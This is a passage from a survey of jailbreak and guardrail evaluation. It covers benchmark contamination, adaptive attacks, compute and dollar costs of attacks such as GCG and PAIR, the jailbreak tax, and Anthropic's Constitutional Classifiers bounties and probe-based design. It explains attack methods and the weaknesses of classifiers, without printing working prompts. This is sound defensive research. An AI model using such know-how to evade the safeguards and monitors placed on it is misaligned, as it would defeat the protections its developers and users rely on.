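Young suggests that the guardrails may have seen the public test prompts during training (contamination), which would explain the loss. They may also have learned the typical style of public benchmarks without seeing the exact prompts (overfitting), or the new prompts may be harder. Young acknowledges that the study does not show which explanation is correct.

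Contamination does occur, with benchmark test prompts ending up in a guardrail's training data. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, had 899 of the 900 test prompts from one benchmark in its training data, which its developers noticed only when they audited the data's sources. Developers usually build guardrails on general language models, which may already have been trained on test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some of these models write out complete test questions from general benchmarks.

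Outsiders often can't tell which prompts a guardrail was trained on. Young counts the JailbreakBench prompts as public, while *GuardNet* (2026) uses 200 prompts from the same benchmark as a blind test of its classifiers, none of which were trained on them.

Contamination doesn't always raise the score, however. Oblakov and colleagues found that 21.3% of the prompts in one English test set overlapped with their training data. When they removed the 199 exact matches, their guardrail's F1 score stayed at 0.823, and under the strictest removal rule it fell only to 0.809. A change in the type of text mattered much more. On two sets they had used during development, the guardrail flagged 4% and 19% of harmless chatbot replies. On a small set they had kept aside until the end, it flagged 56% of harmless replies that continued a role-play started by a jailbreak attempt.

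*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) also counts this kind of overfitting as contamination and calls it distributional. The test items are new, but their pattern is so common in the training data that a model can succeed without the intended reasoning. Searching the training data for copied prompts would not reveal it.

There is also good evidence that Young's new prompts were harder. Across all ten guardrails, the error rate was 96.8% on requests framed as corporate business and 76.6% on those framed as research, compared with between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench's direct requests. The error rate was about 55% on the two collections of public jailbreaks, so publication alone had not made those prompts easy to catch.

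Some of the labels are debatable. The new prompts include a plea for a late refund and a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Most guardrails' policies would allow both, but Young's scoring appears to count that as a miss. The annotators' close agreement shows that they applied Young's definition of harm consistently, but the guardrails' developers may define harm differently. Young also wrote the prompts around attacks that seemed likely to succeed. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's loss.

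A tester could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. New prompts in the same direct style as the public ones would test for memorisation, and public requests rewritten in a corporate style would test the effect of framing. The cause matters less to an operator facing attackers than whether the labels are right, since attackers can use a business framing as easily as Young did.

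### Other evaluations from 2026

Oblakov and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, covering 35 guardrails and 44 datasets. The median guardrail missed 22.2% of harmful items and flagged 22.7% of harmless ones. That false positive rate is far higher than most operators could accept, but the datasets include harmless prompts that testers chose because they look suspicious.

False positive rates vary widely depending on which harmless prompts are tested. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. Oblakov and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 flagged 24% of harmless Russian requests with altered spelling or wording. Operators whose users write informally or make many typos could therefore see many more false positives than they would expect from an English benchmark.

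On TRACE, PolyGuard-8B had the best F1 score for prompts, missing 9.6% of harmful ones and flagging 9.1% of harmless ones. Judging the main model's answers was harder, and the best guardrail for this task, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of harmful answers and flagged 14.8% of harmless ones. Its F1 score fell from 86% to 35% when the attacker had encoded the original request.

Which guardrail does better also depends on the test. Young found that smaller models did better than larger ones from the same family, with Llama Guard 3 1B ahead of the 8B version and ShieldGemma-2B ahead of the 9B version. In TRACE, the larger model led by more than ten points in both families. The instructions given to a guardrail can matter as much as its size. Across the seven instruction templates Young tried, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one point.

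Most benchmarks also leave out the main model, although a guardrail adds little protection if it flags only requests that the main model would have refused. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on 105 harmful requests that a main model had answered, and the guardrail caught only 5% of them. Retraining raised this share to between 41% and 99%, depending on the method, but it also raised the false positive rate on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 1.6% to between 13% and 37%. The method with the best balance caught 90% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

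### Fixed and adaptive tests

A developer who knows the test prompts can adjust a guardrail until it blocks them, without making it harder to evade with other prompts. An adaptive test lets the attacker study the defence and change the attack in response. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported near-zero failure rates for the majority. The researchers deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, so the result shows that these defences can fail but not how much effort an attacker needs.

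Some newer papers still rely on fixed attacks. *SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) reports that its defence stopped 91% of attacks on one model and all attacks on another, while the protected models refused 8% and 12% of harmless but sensitive requests. The tests used three existing attacks, none of them designed to evade this defence.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) includes adaptive tests. The paper's guardrail compares each prompt first with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, then with summaries of 30 papers on jailbreak methods. An output check compares the main model's answer with about 900 answers from earlier jailbreaks. The guardrail detected 93.9% of attacks against ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. The guardrail flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4.

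In the first adaptive test, Chang and colleagues added five standard kinds of text meant to confuse the guardrail. In the worst case, detection by the input check fell from 93.1% to 85.9%, so the share of attacks it missed doubled from 6.9% to 14.1%. They attribute the drop to the added text making the prompts look less like known jailbreaks, and saw no sign that the text had taken control of the guardrail. The test is only weakly adaptive, because the added text did not change in response to earlier results.

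In the second test, a language model replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping once a prompt no longer resembled the known jailbreaks. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 passed this comparison, 48 passed the whole input check, and 20 (1.4%) produced a jailbreak. A larger share of the original prompts, 4.9%, had produced a jailbreak.

This lower rate doesn't show that the guardrail resists adaptive attackers. An attacker can also try the original wording, so adding paraphrases can't reduce the share of requests that eventually succeed. The procedure also stopped as soon as a prompt evaded the first comparison, even if a later check flagged it. A stronger attacker would have kept revising the prompt, using the system's final verdict and the quality of the answer to choose each change.

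GuardrailAgent also had an advantage in the main test, since its 30 papers include those that introduced several of the attacks. It detected every prompt from two attacks that use fixed role-play templates, but only 70% to 77% of those from PAIR, which rewrites each prompt in response to the main model's replies. The three main models were old and deliberately weak, so the test makes the guardrail's contribution easier to see but gives little evidence of how it would work with a current model.

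A test with an adaptive attacker is not necessarily a strong test. In *False Floors* (2026), an attacker who used earlier results to choose one attack template for a whole group of models succeeded 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.3% for an attacker with a fixed template. An attacker who knew which model was the target, and chose a template for each, succeeded about ten percentage points more often. To judge an adaptive test, a reader needs to know what the attacker could see, what they were optimising and how many queries they could make.

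### From a benchmark score to repeated attempts

A benchmark usually contains only one wording of each request, so it can't show whether a miss rate such as HaloGuard's 9.5% comes from a few requests that always get past the classifier or from many that occasionally do. ASR@N depends heavily on this difference.

The Russian test by Oblakov and colleagues contains more of the necessary information, because it includes eight altered versions of each of 345 harmful requests. Their guardrail missed 4.1% of the originals and 12.3% of the altered versions. Informal rewriting, which was not among the alterations used in training, worked best and got 30.7% of requests past the guardrail. An attacker who tried all eight versions would have got at least 31% of the requests through, and 98% if no request got through in more than one version. The 12.3% average is compatible with both figures, but testers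 could settle the matter by reporting the share of requests for which at least one version got through.

Even that figure would measure only whether text gets past the guardrail. In GuardrailAgent's paraphrasing test, fewer than half of the prompts that passed the input check led to a jailbreak.

At HaloGuard's false positive rate of 4.3%, someone who sends 100 harmless queries would trigger about four flags, so a rule that closed accounts after three flags would remove many ordinary users. The rate in normal use may be lower, because benchmarks often include harmless prompts that look suspicious. Operators have to measure the rate on their own traffic before setting such a rule.

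A fixed benchmark is most useful for identifying weak guardrails. If a guardrail misses a fifth of published attacks, someone copying prompts from the internet will probably get past it within a few tries. A low miss rate shows that the guardrail blocks most of those prompts, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many new wordings an attacker would have to try before one succeeded.

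## Experiments that measure what an attack costs

Even an exact count of the wordings an attacker must try would not measure the effort an attack takes, because one query may contain a template copied from the internet and another text that took a computer hours to find or a specialist a week to write. Cryptographers rate a system by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it, and researchers have begun to look for a similar measure for jailbreaks.

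### Counting computation instead of queries

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. For a language model, reading or writing a text takes roughly

FLOPs = 2 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that make up the model and tokens are the word fragments it processes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore uses about 4 trillion operations (4 TFLOPs) to write a 250-token answer.

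The experiments compared three kinds of attack. JailBroken puts the request into one of a few ready-made templates, so each try requires only the model's answer and an automated judge's verdict. PAIR also runs a second language model, which rewrites the request after each failure. GCG uses gradients, so it works only on a model whose parameters the attacker can read. In each round, it tests 128 small changes to a string of text added to the request and submits the best one. On an 8-billion-parameter model with a 100-token input, one round takes about 210 TFLOPs, as much computation as 50 ordinary answers, but is counted as a single query.

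The ten target models came from three families and had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. One family, Tulu 3, includes published versions from four stages of training. All the models except the Tulu 3 base model had refusal training, and none had a separate guardrail. Each attack could make up to ten queries for each of the 200 requests in HarmBench and the 100 in JailbreakBench, and the team repeated every run ten times.

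### Reading a curve of success against computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues plot attack success rate (ASR) against the average computation spent per request. The numbers below are an invented example of one attack on two defences.

| | 10 TFLOPs | 50 TFLOPs | 200 TFLOPs | 1,000 TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR against defence A | 5% | 20% | 55% | 90% |
| ASR against defence B | 20% | 30% | 35% | 40% |

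Defence A looks better at 50 TFLOPs, but by 200 TFLOPs defence B lets less through. A therefore suits an operator who mainly faces casual attackers, while B suits one who faces determined attackers. A test that stopped at 50 TFLOPs would make A look better for both operators.

Their main summary measure is the computation spent per request by the time the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. In the example, this is a little under 200 TFLOPs for A. The attack never succeeds on half of the requests against B, so the measure favours B and doesn't reflect its weakness against attacks that use little computation. The measure also averages over requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded, so the computation per success at that point is twice as high.

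Curves measured in experiments can also cross. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version of it given extra safety training. Against the PAIR attack, Qwen3-4B held up better than SafeRL at low budgets but worse at high ones.

### Training, size and type of harm

Each table cell shows how many TFLOPs per request an attack used to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests, followed by its attack success rate (ASR) after ten queries.

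| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, after fine-tuning on example answers | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, after training on checkable tasks | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
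| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

More training did not always make a model more robust. Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after the first stage of fine-tuning, and the two later stages undid much of that gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the later training data covered few attacks and that rewards for correct answers may have weakened refusals, but they did not test either explanation. SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, resisted PAIR better than the original, but GCG succeeded against it almost twice as often, perhaps because its training used attacks written in ordinary language.

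Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted GCG better but were hardly more resistant to templates. From the smallest model to the largest, the success rate fell from 99% to 73% for GCG and from 99% to 94% for templates. These rates are better evidence of resistance than the computation needed to reach 50% success, which rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for templates and so exaggerates the contrast. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so GCG would need about 15 times as much computation even if it took no extra rounds. For templates, most of the 8 TFLOPs used on the smallest model must come from the judge, because one answer from that model takes only about 0.25 TFLOPs. The judge uses about the same amount of computation whichever model is attacked, which masks the growth in the rest.

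The computation an attack needed also depended on the kind of harm requested. When template attacks were used against SafeRL, reaching a 50% success rate took about five times as much computation for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests. On JailbreakBench, the largest gap between categories was about threefold. Both figures come from a single model, and each category contains few requests. If the pattern holds more widely, an average across categories will overstate the protection against someone who wants help with cybercrime.

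An attacker can also do the computationally heavy search on one model and use the result on another, so the target's operator sees none of the search. GCG text optimised on a small open model succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests to Qwen3-8B and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate rose over the first few queries and then levelled off, so more computation on the small model would probably not have helped much.

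The measurements have several weaknesses. The judge saw PAIR's rewritten request instead of the original, and in one published example it counted a harmless answer as a success because the rewriting had removed the harm. PAIR's success rates are therefore probably too high. The reported computation totals also conflict with the stated text lengths. Those lengths imply that a single verdict from the judge takes about 30 TFLOPs, which is more than the reported total for some attacks. The budget of ten queries is also small, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that experiments with fixed computation support only limited conclusions, because more computation on either side could change the success rate drastically.

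All of these attacks were cheap. A GCG run over 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics card. If the card rents for $1 an hour, each request costs at most 5 cents, so even a 20-fold difference in computation would deter few people who wanted an answer.

### Calls, tokens and dollars

*Fair ASR* rejects computation as the main measure for attacks on closed models, because outsiders do not know how much computation such a model uses. Calls to the target and calls to the attacker's own model are also not interchangeable, since an attacker can run their own model unobserved for as long as they like, while every call to the target risks being flagged. The study therefore counts the two separately.

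Its comparison of 11 attacks shows how much the two counts can differ. ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests, reached an average attack success rate of 98.7% with only 3.9 target calls per request, but it used the attacker's model heavily before each call. PAIR used the attacker's model less and the target more. Rankings again changed with the budget: on Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N sampling after five calls but trailed it after 100.

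Computation is the better measure when the attacker can download the guardrail and work on it privately. For a hosted system that closes accounts, the number of calls to the target matters more, and the cost formula of Debenedetti and colleagues can weight the calls that are flagged.

Token counts are easier to convert into money, because companies usually charge by the token. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) found that attacks with similar success rates used very different numbers of tokens per query, and *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) measures an attack's overhead in both tokens and time. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead combines success and effort in one score, which gives an immediate success 1 point and a success on the last permitted step 0.8. An attack that always succeeds on the last step therefore gets the same score as one that succeeds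 immediately on 80% of requests and fails on the rest. The researchers chose these point values without deriving them from any measured cost.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated the dollar cost of attacking current commercial models with their safeguards in place. They combined 67 known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cybercrime. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the cost for those models.

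The same study shows how much skill matters. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, chose another 500 combinations of the same techniques.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

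An expert attack was thus about 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. Timm and colleagues note that their prices assume access to their tools, so the prices are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an outsider would pay. The study left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. The two models that resisted every attack in the study may still be vulnerable to adaptive ones.

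### The jailbreak tax

The modification cost of a disguised request includes any loss in the quality of the answer. This loss is hard to measure directly, because grading instructions for a weapon takes expertise, and a model that refuses the undisguised request gives no answer to compare against.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to decline mathematics or biology questions, then used eight attacks to get answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, so that the model's existing training made it refuse. As a control, they reworded the same problems to mention unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects, and kept only those the model still solved.

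They define the loss as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy,

and count only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks. PAIR reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, while filling the prompt with many examples of compliant answers barely reduced it. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the questions, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Telling the models to ignore the instruction to refuse restored full accuracy, so the attacks caused the loss, not the training or instructions that made the models refuse. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between the loss and an attack's success rate, the size of the model or the difficulty of the questions.

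A jailbreak can succeed and still produce a poor answer. Rewriting a question may drop a detail it depends on. A model may misread a request in code, or read it correctly but reason badly because it must also write its answer in code. Small errors then accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. In one example, a jailbroken model fully explained its solution to an arithmetic problem but made a mistake partway through and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. An attacker who cannot check the answer may not notice such a mistake.

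Counting lost answer quality can reverse a ranking of attacks by computation. Suppose a rewriting attack uses 80 TFLOPs per answer and leaves 10% of answers correct, while a gradient-based attack uses 520 and leaves them all correct. Each correct answer then takes 800 TFLOPs with the first attack and 520 with the second. Some evidence supports this pattern. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that text from GCG, a gradient-based attack, caused no broad loss of ability in two small Llama models, although the older one scored lower on one of six tests.

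*Constitutional Classifiers++* measured how two attacks affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. One attack cut the score from 74% to 32%, and the other left it at 49%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and 32% is little better than chance.

Anthropic is concerned about the gap between the two attacks because new techniques may reduce the score even less. Attackers can choose the most effective technique, so once one of them finds a method that evades the guardrail with little loss of quality, the heavy losses from other methods no longer protect anyone.

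### Smaller losses in stronger models

A year after the original study, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of increasing ability. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would. The table shows accuracy on five science tests for the weakest model and for the strongest, which ran at maximum reasoning effort.

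| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Nearly two-thirds of Opus's loss came from CloningScenarios, which requires long chains of reasoning. Across all the models, accuracy tended to fall more on reasoning-heavy tests than on recall tests, though five tests are too few to establish the pattern.

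These results seem to contradict the finding that the jailbreak tax is no lower for larger models. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 encoded the request, and Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models decoded requests that weaker ones could not. PAIR and TAP, which had the highest tax in the earlier study, use a language model to rewrite each question. None of the 28 did this, so the tax for such attacks may not have fallen as much.

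Most of the 28 jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The most complex codes sometimes could, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for text to place before a request. It evaded the classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. When Zhu and colleagues compared 135 pieces of text from one search, those that evaded the classifier more thoroughly did not produce worse answers.

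Jailbreaks may still be less useful on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out biology research tasks with tools and helper models. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on the single-question tests. The model often returned to plain language partway through a task, which a monitor could have caught, so the test doesn't show how well a fully disguised attack would work. An attacker who adapted the jailbreaks to such tasks might lose less performance.

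All these measurements use harmless questions, most of them multiple choice. Recognising a correct option is easier than writing a complete laboratory procedure, so the tests may understate the loss on a real harmful request. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release, unless they have measured it for that model, jailbreak and task.

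### Skill and development time

Measures of computation leave out most of the work people do. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack with zero FLOPs, however long people took to write them. The templates in the experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues appear to take little effort partly because the work of writing them isn't counted. The dollar prices from Timm and colleagues likewise exclude the work of collecting and adapting the 67 techniques, and the years the red-teamer spent learning which ones to combine.

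The time red-teamers report is the closest thing to a measure of human effort. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the four universal jailbreaks against an older guardrail took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one against a later design took 100 hours. These figures cover only successful attempts and don't adjust for skill, so a novice might need far longer or never succeed. Someone who gets a finished jailbreak from its inventor doesn't have to spend that time.

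## Red teaming and bug bounties against deployed classifiers

Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security holes. Anthropic has run several on Constitutional Classifiers, guardrails that it trains to block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The published results include how many hours people spent attacking these guardrails, how many queries they sent and how often they succeeded.

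### Training classifiers from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for what the guardrail should allow and block. The version for chemical weapons permits topics such as high-school chemistry and common medicines, and restricts topics such as acquiring and purifying controlled chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions on all these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and use a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They also add harmless texts from contractors. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

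The designers use this data to train an input classifier, which reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which reads only the main model's answer. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If an estimate exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer there.

The system doesn't restart an answer it has stopped, so what matters is the highest estimate so far. Training on that maximum alone can be unstable, so Sharma and colleagues used a mixture,

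score = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far,

and raised ω from 0 to 1 during training. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the third token's score is 0.3 at the start of training, 0.5 when ω is 0.5, and 0.7 at the end.

### The first bounty

The first bounty tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 actively participated. They received ten target questions and a description of the system's design, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs and participants' own reports that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. In its headline figure, Anthropic more cautiously reported "over 3,000 hours".

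To grade the answers, the team asked a model without safeguards each question, then had a language model turn those answers into a list of key points. A participant's answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so a contest with different questions could have produced a universal jailbreak or far fewer partial ones.

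Many of the successes came from weaknesses in the grading. Some participants reworded questions in such mild terms that they lost much of their harmful meaning, and others obtained answers that earned points by being very long. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A real attacker could have exploited that error too, and a test of the classifier alone would have missed it.

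Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The attack success rate (ASR) was about 16% on a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rate without safeguards was low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions. Most of the reduction from that rate came from the classifiers.

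A partial jailbreak may be of little use to someone who needs help with a long process. In a simple model, Sharma and colleagues gave an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. If every step needs a detailed answer and the steps are independent, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. The real chance could be much higher, because an attacker might find the missing steps in a textbook or already know them.

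The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the bounty tested the guardrail at a threshold few users would tolerate. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, which was not a large reward for the effort.

### A usable version and the public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues then built a version for everyday use that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

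The automated test included types of attack not found in the training data. However, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks in their own collection, which slightly favours the system. Also, none of the prompts changed in response to the classifiers' decisions.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count apparently leaves out anyone who tried that level and failed.

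Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's jailbreak to be borderline universal, because its inventor had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the technique to several questions. The other two passed without a universal jailbreak. The four received $55,000 in total.

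The prototype survived a similar number of hours without a universal jailbreak, but this alone doesn't show that it was harder to break. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would find an average of 1.3 in 4,720 hours, and would find none about 28% of the time. The prototype's high refusal rate is better evidence that it was harder to break.

All four successes came in the last two of the seven days. If success had been equally likely on every day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)^4, or 0.7%. Some delay was inevitable, because participants had to work through the levels in order and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day. Participants were probably also learning as they went.

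The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways, although real attackers have more than a week. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

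### Judging the question and the answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Some attacks scattered a request through a long, harmless text, and others made the main model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and the answer together as the main model writes the answer. This takes about 50% more compute than the older design, because a larger model reads every answer. To reduce this, Anthropic's researchers put a smaller classifier in front, which passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The small classifier can have many false positives because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

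In the final design, the researchers replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which scores each token by a weighted sum of the main model's activations, like the linear filter described earlier. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes internally for every token. Because the main model has already computed them, the probe adds almost no computation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

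Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer is difficult, because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, and a probe trained equally on every token would learn to give that sentence a 50% chance of being harmful. The researchers therefore weight each token's error by

weight at token t = exp(z_t / τ) / sum of exp(z / τ) over all tokens,

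where z is the probe's score, positive for harmful and negative for harmless, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. They set τ to 1. If an answer has scores of −4, −4 and 4, the last token gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for judging the opening harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer also gets a high weight, which discourages the probe from making one.

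They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3.25, so one odd word doesn't make the whole passage look harmful.

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system calls an exchange classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming support this combination. The probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did better than either. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were also less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, which suggests that each catches some attacks the other misses. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal state than its final output. These tests can't confirm this,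 because the red teamers were not trying to fool a probe.

### Costs and refusals of the final system

Anthropic ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic presents the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the actual false positive rate could be lower.

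The company also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. When the researchers rebuilt the older design with newer thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the improvement about a third. The two-stage system without a probe refused even less, at 0.036%.

The saving in computation is much larger, since the final system uses 3.5% as much as the rebuilt older design. If the older design still added 23.7% to the main model's computation, the new one would add 0.8%, consistent with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%.

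### What one finding in 198,000 attempts implies

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer all eight.

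One finding in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005 per thousand, but a single event says little about the underlying rate. If every attempt had the same small chance of success, independently of the others, the number of findings would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With an expected number of findings λ, the chance of seeing one or none is

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ).

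If λ is the expected number of events in 198,000 attempts, the Poisson probability of seeing at most one is (1 + λ)e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 4.74. An event seen once therefore has a 95% upper bound of 0.024 per thousand attempts, nearly five times the measured rate. The attempts produced no universal jailbreaks, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 3. The upper bound for universal jailbreaks is therefore 0.015 per thousand, or one in 66,000 attempts.

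The table applies the same calculation to all four systems that the researchers tested.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Two-stage system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.024 |

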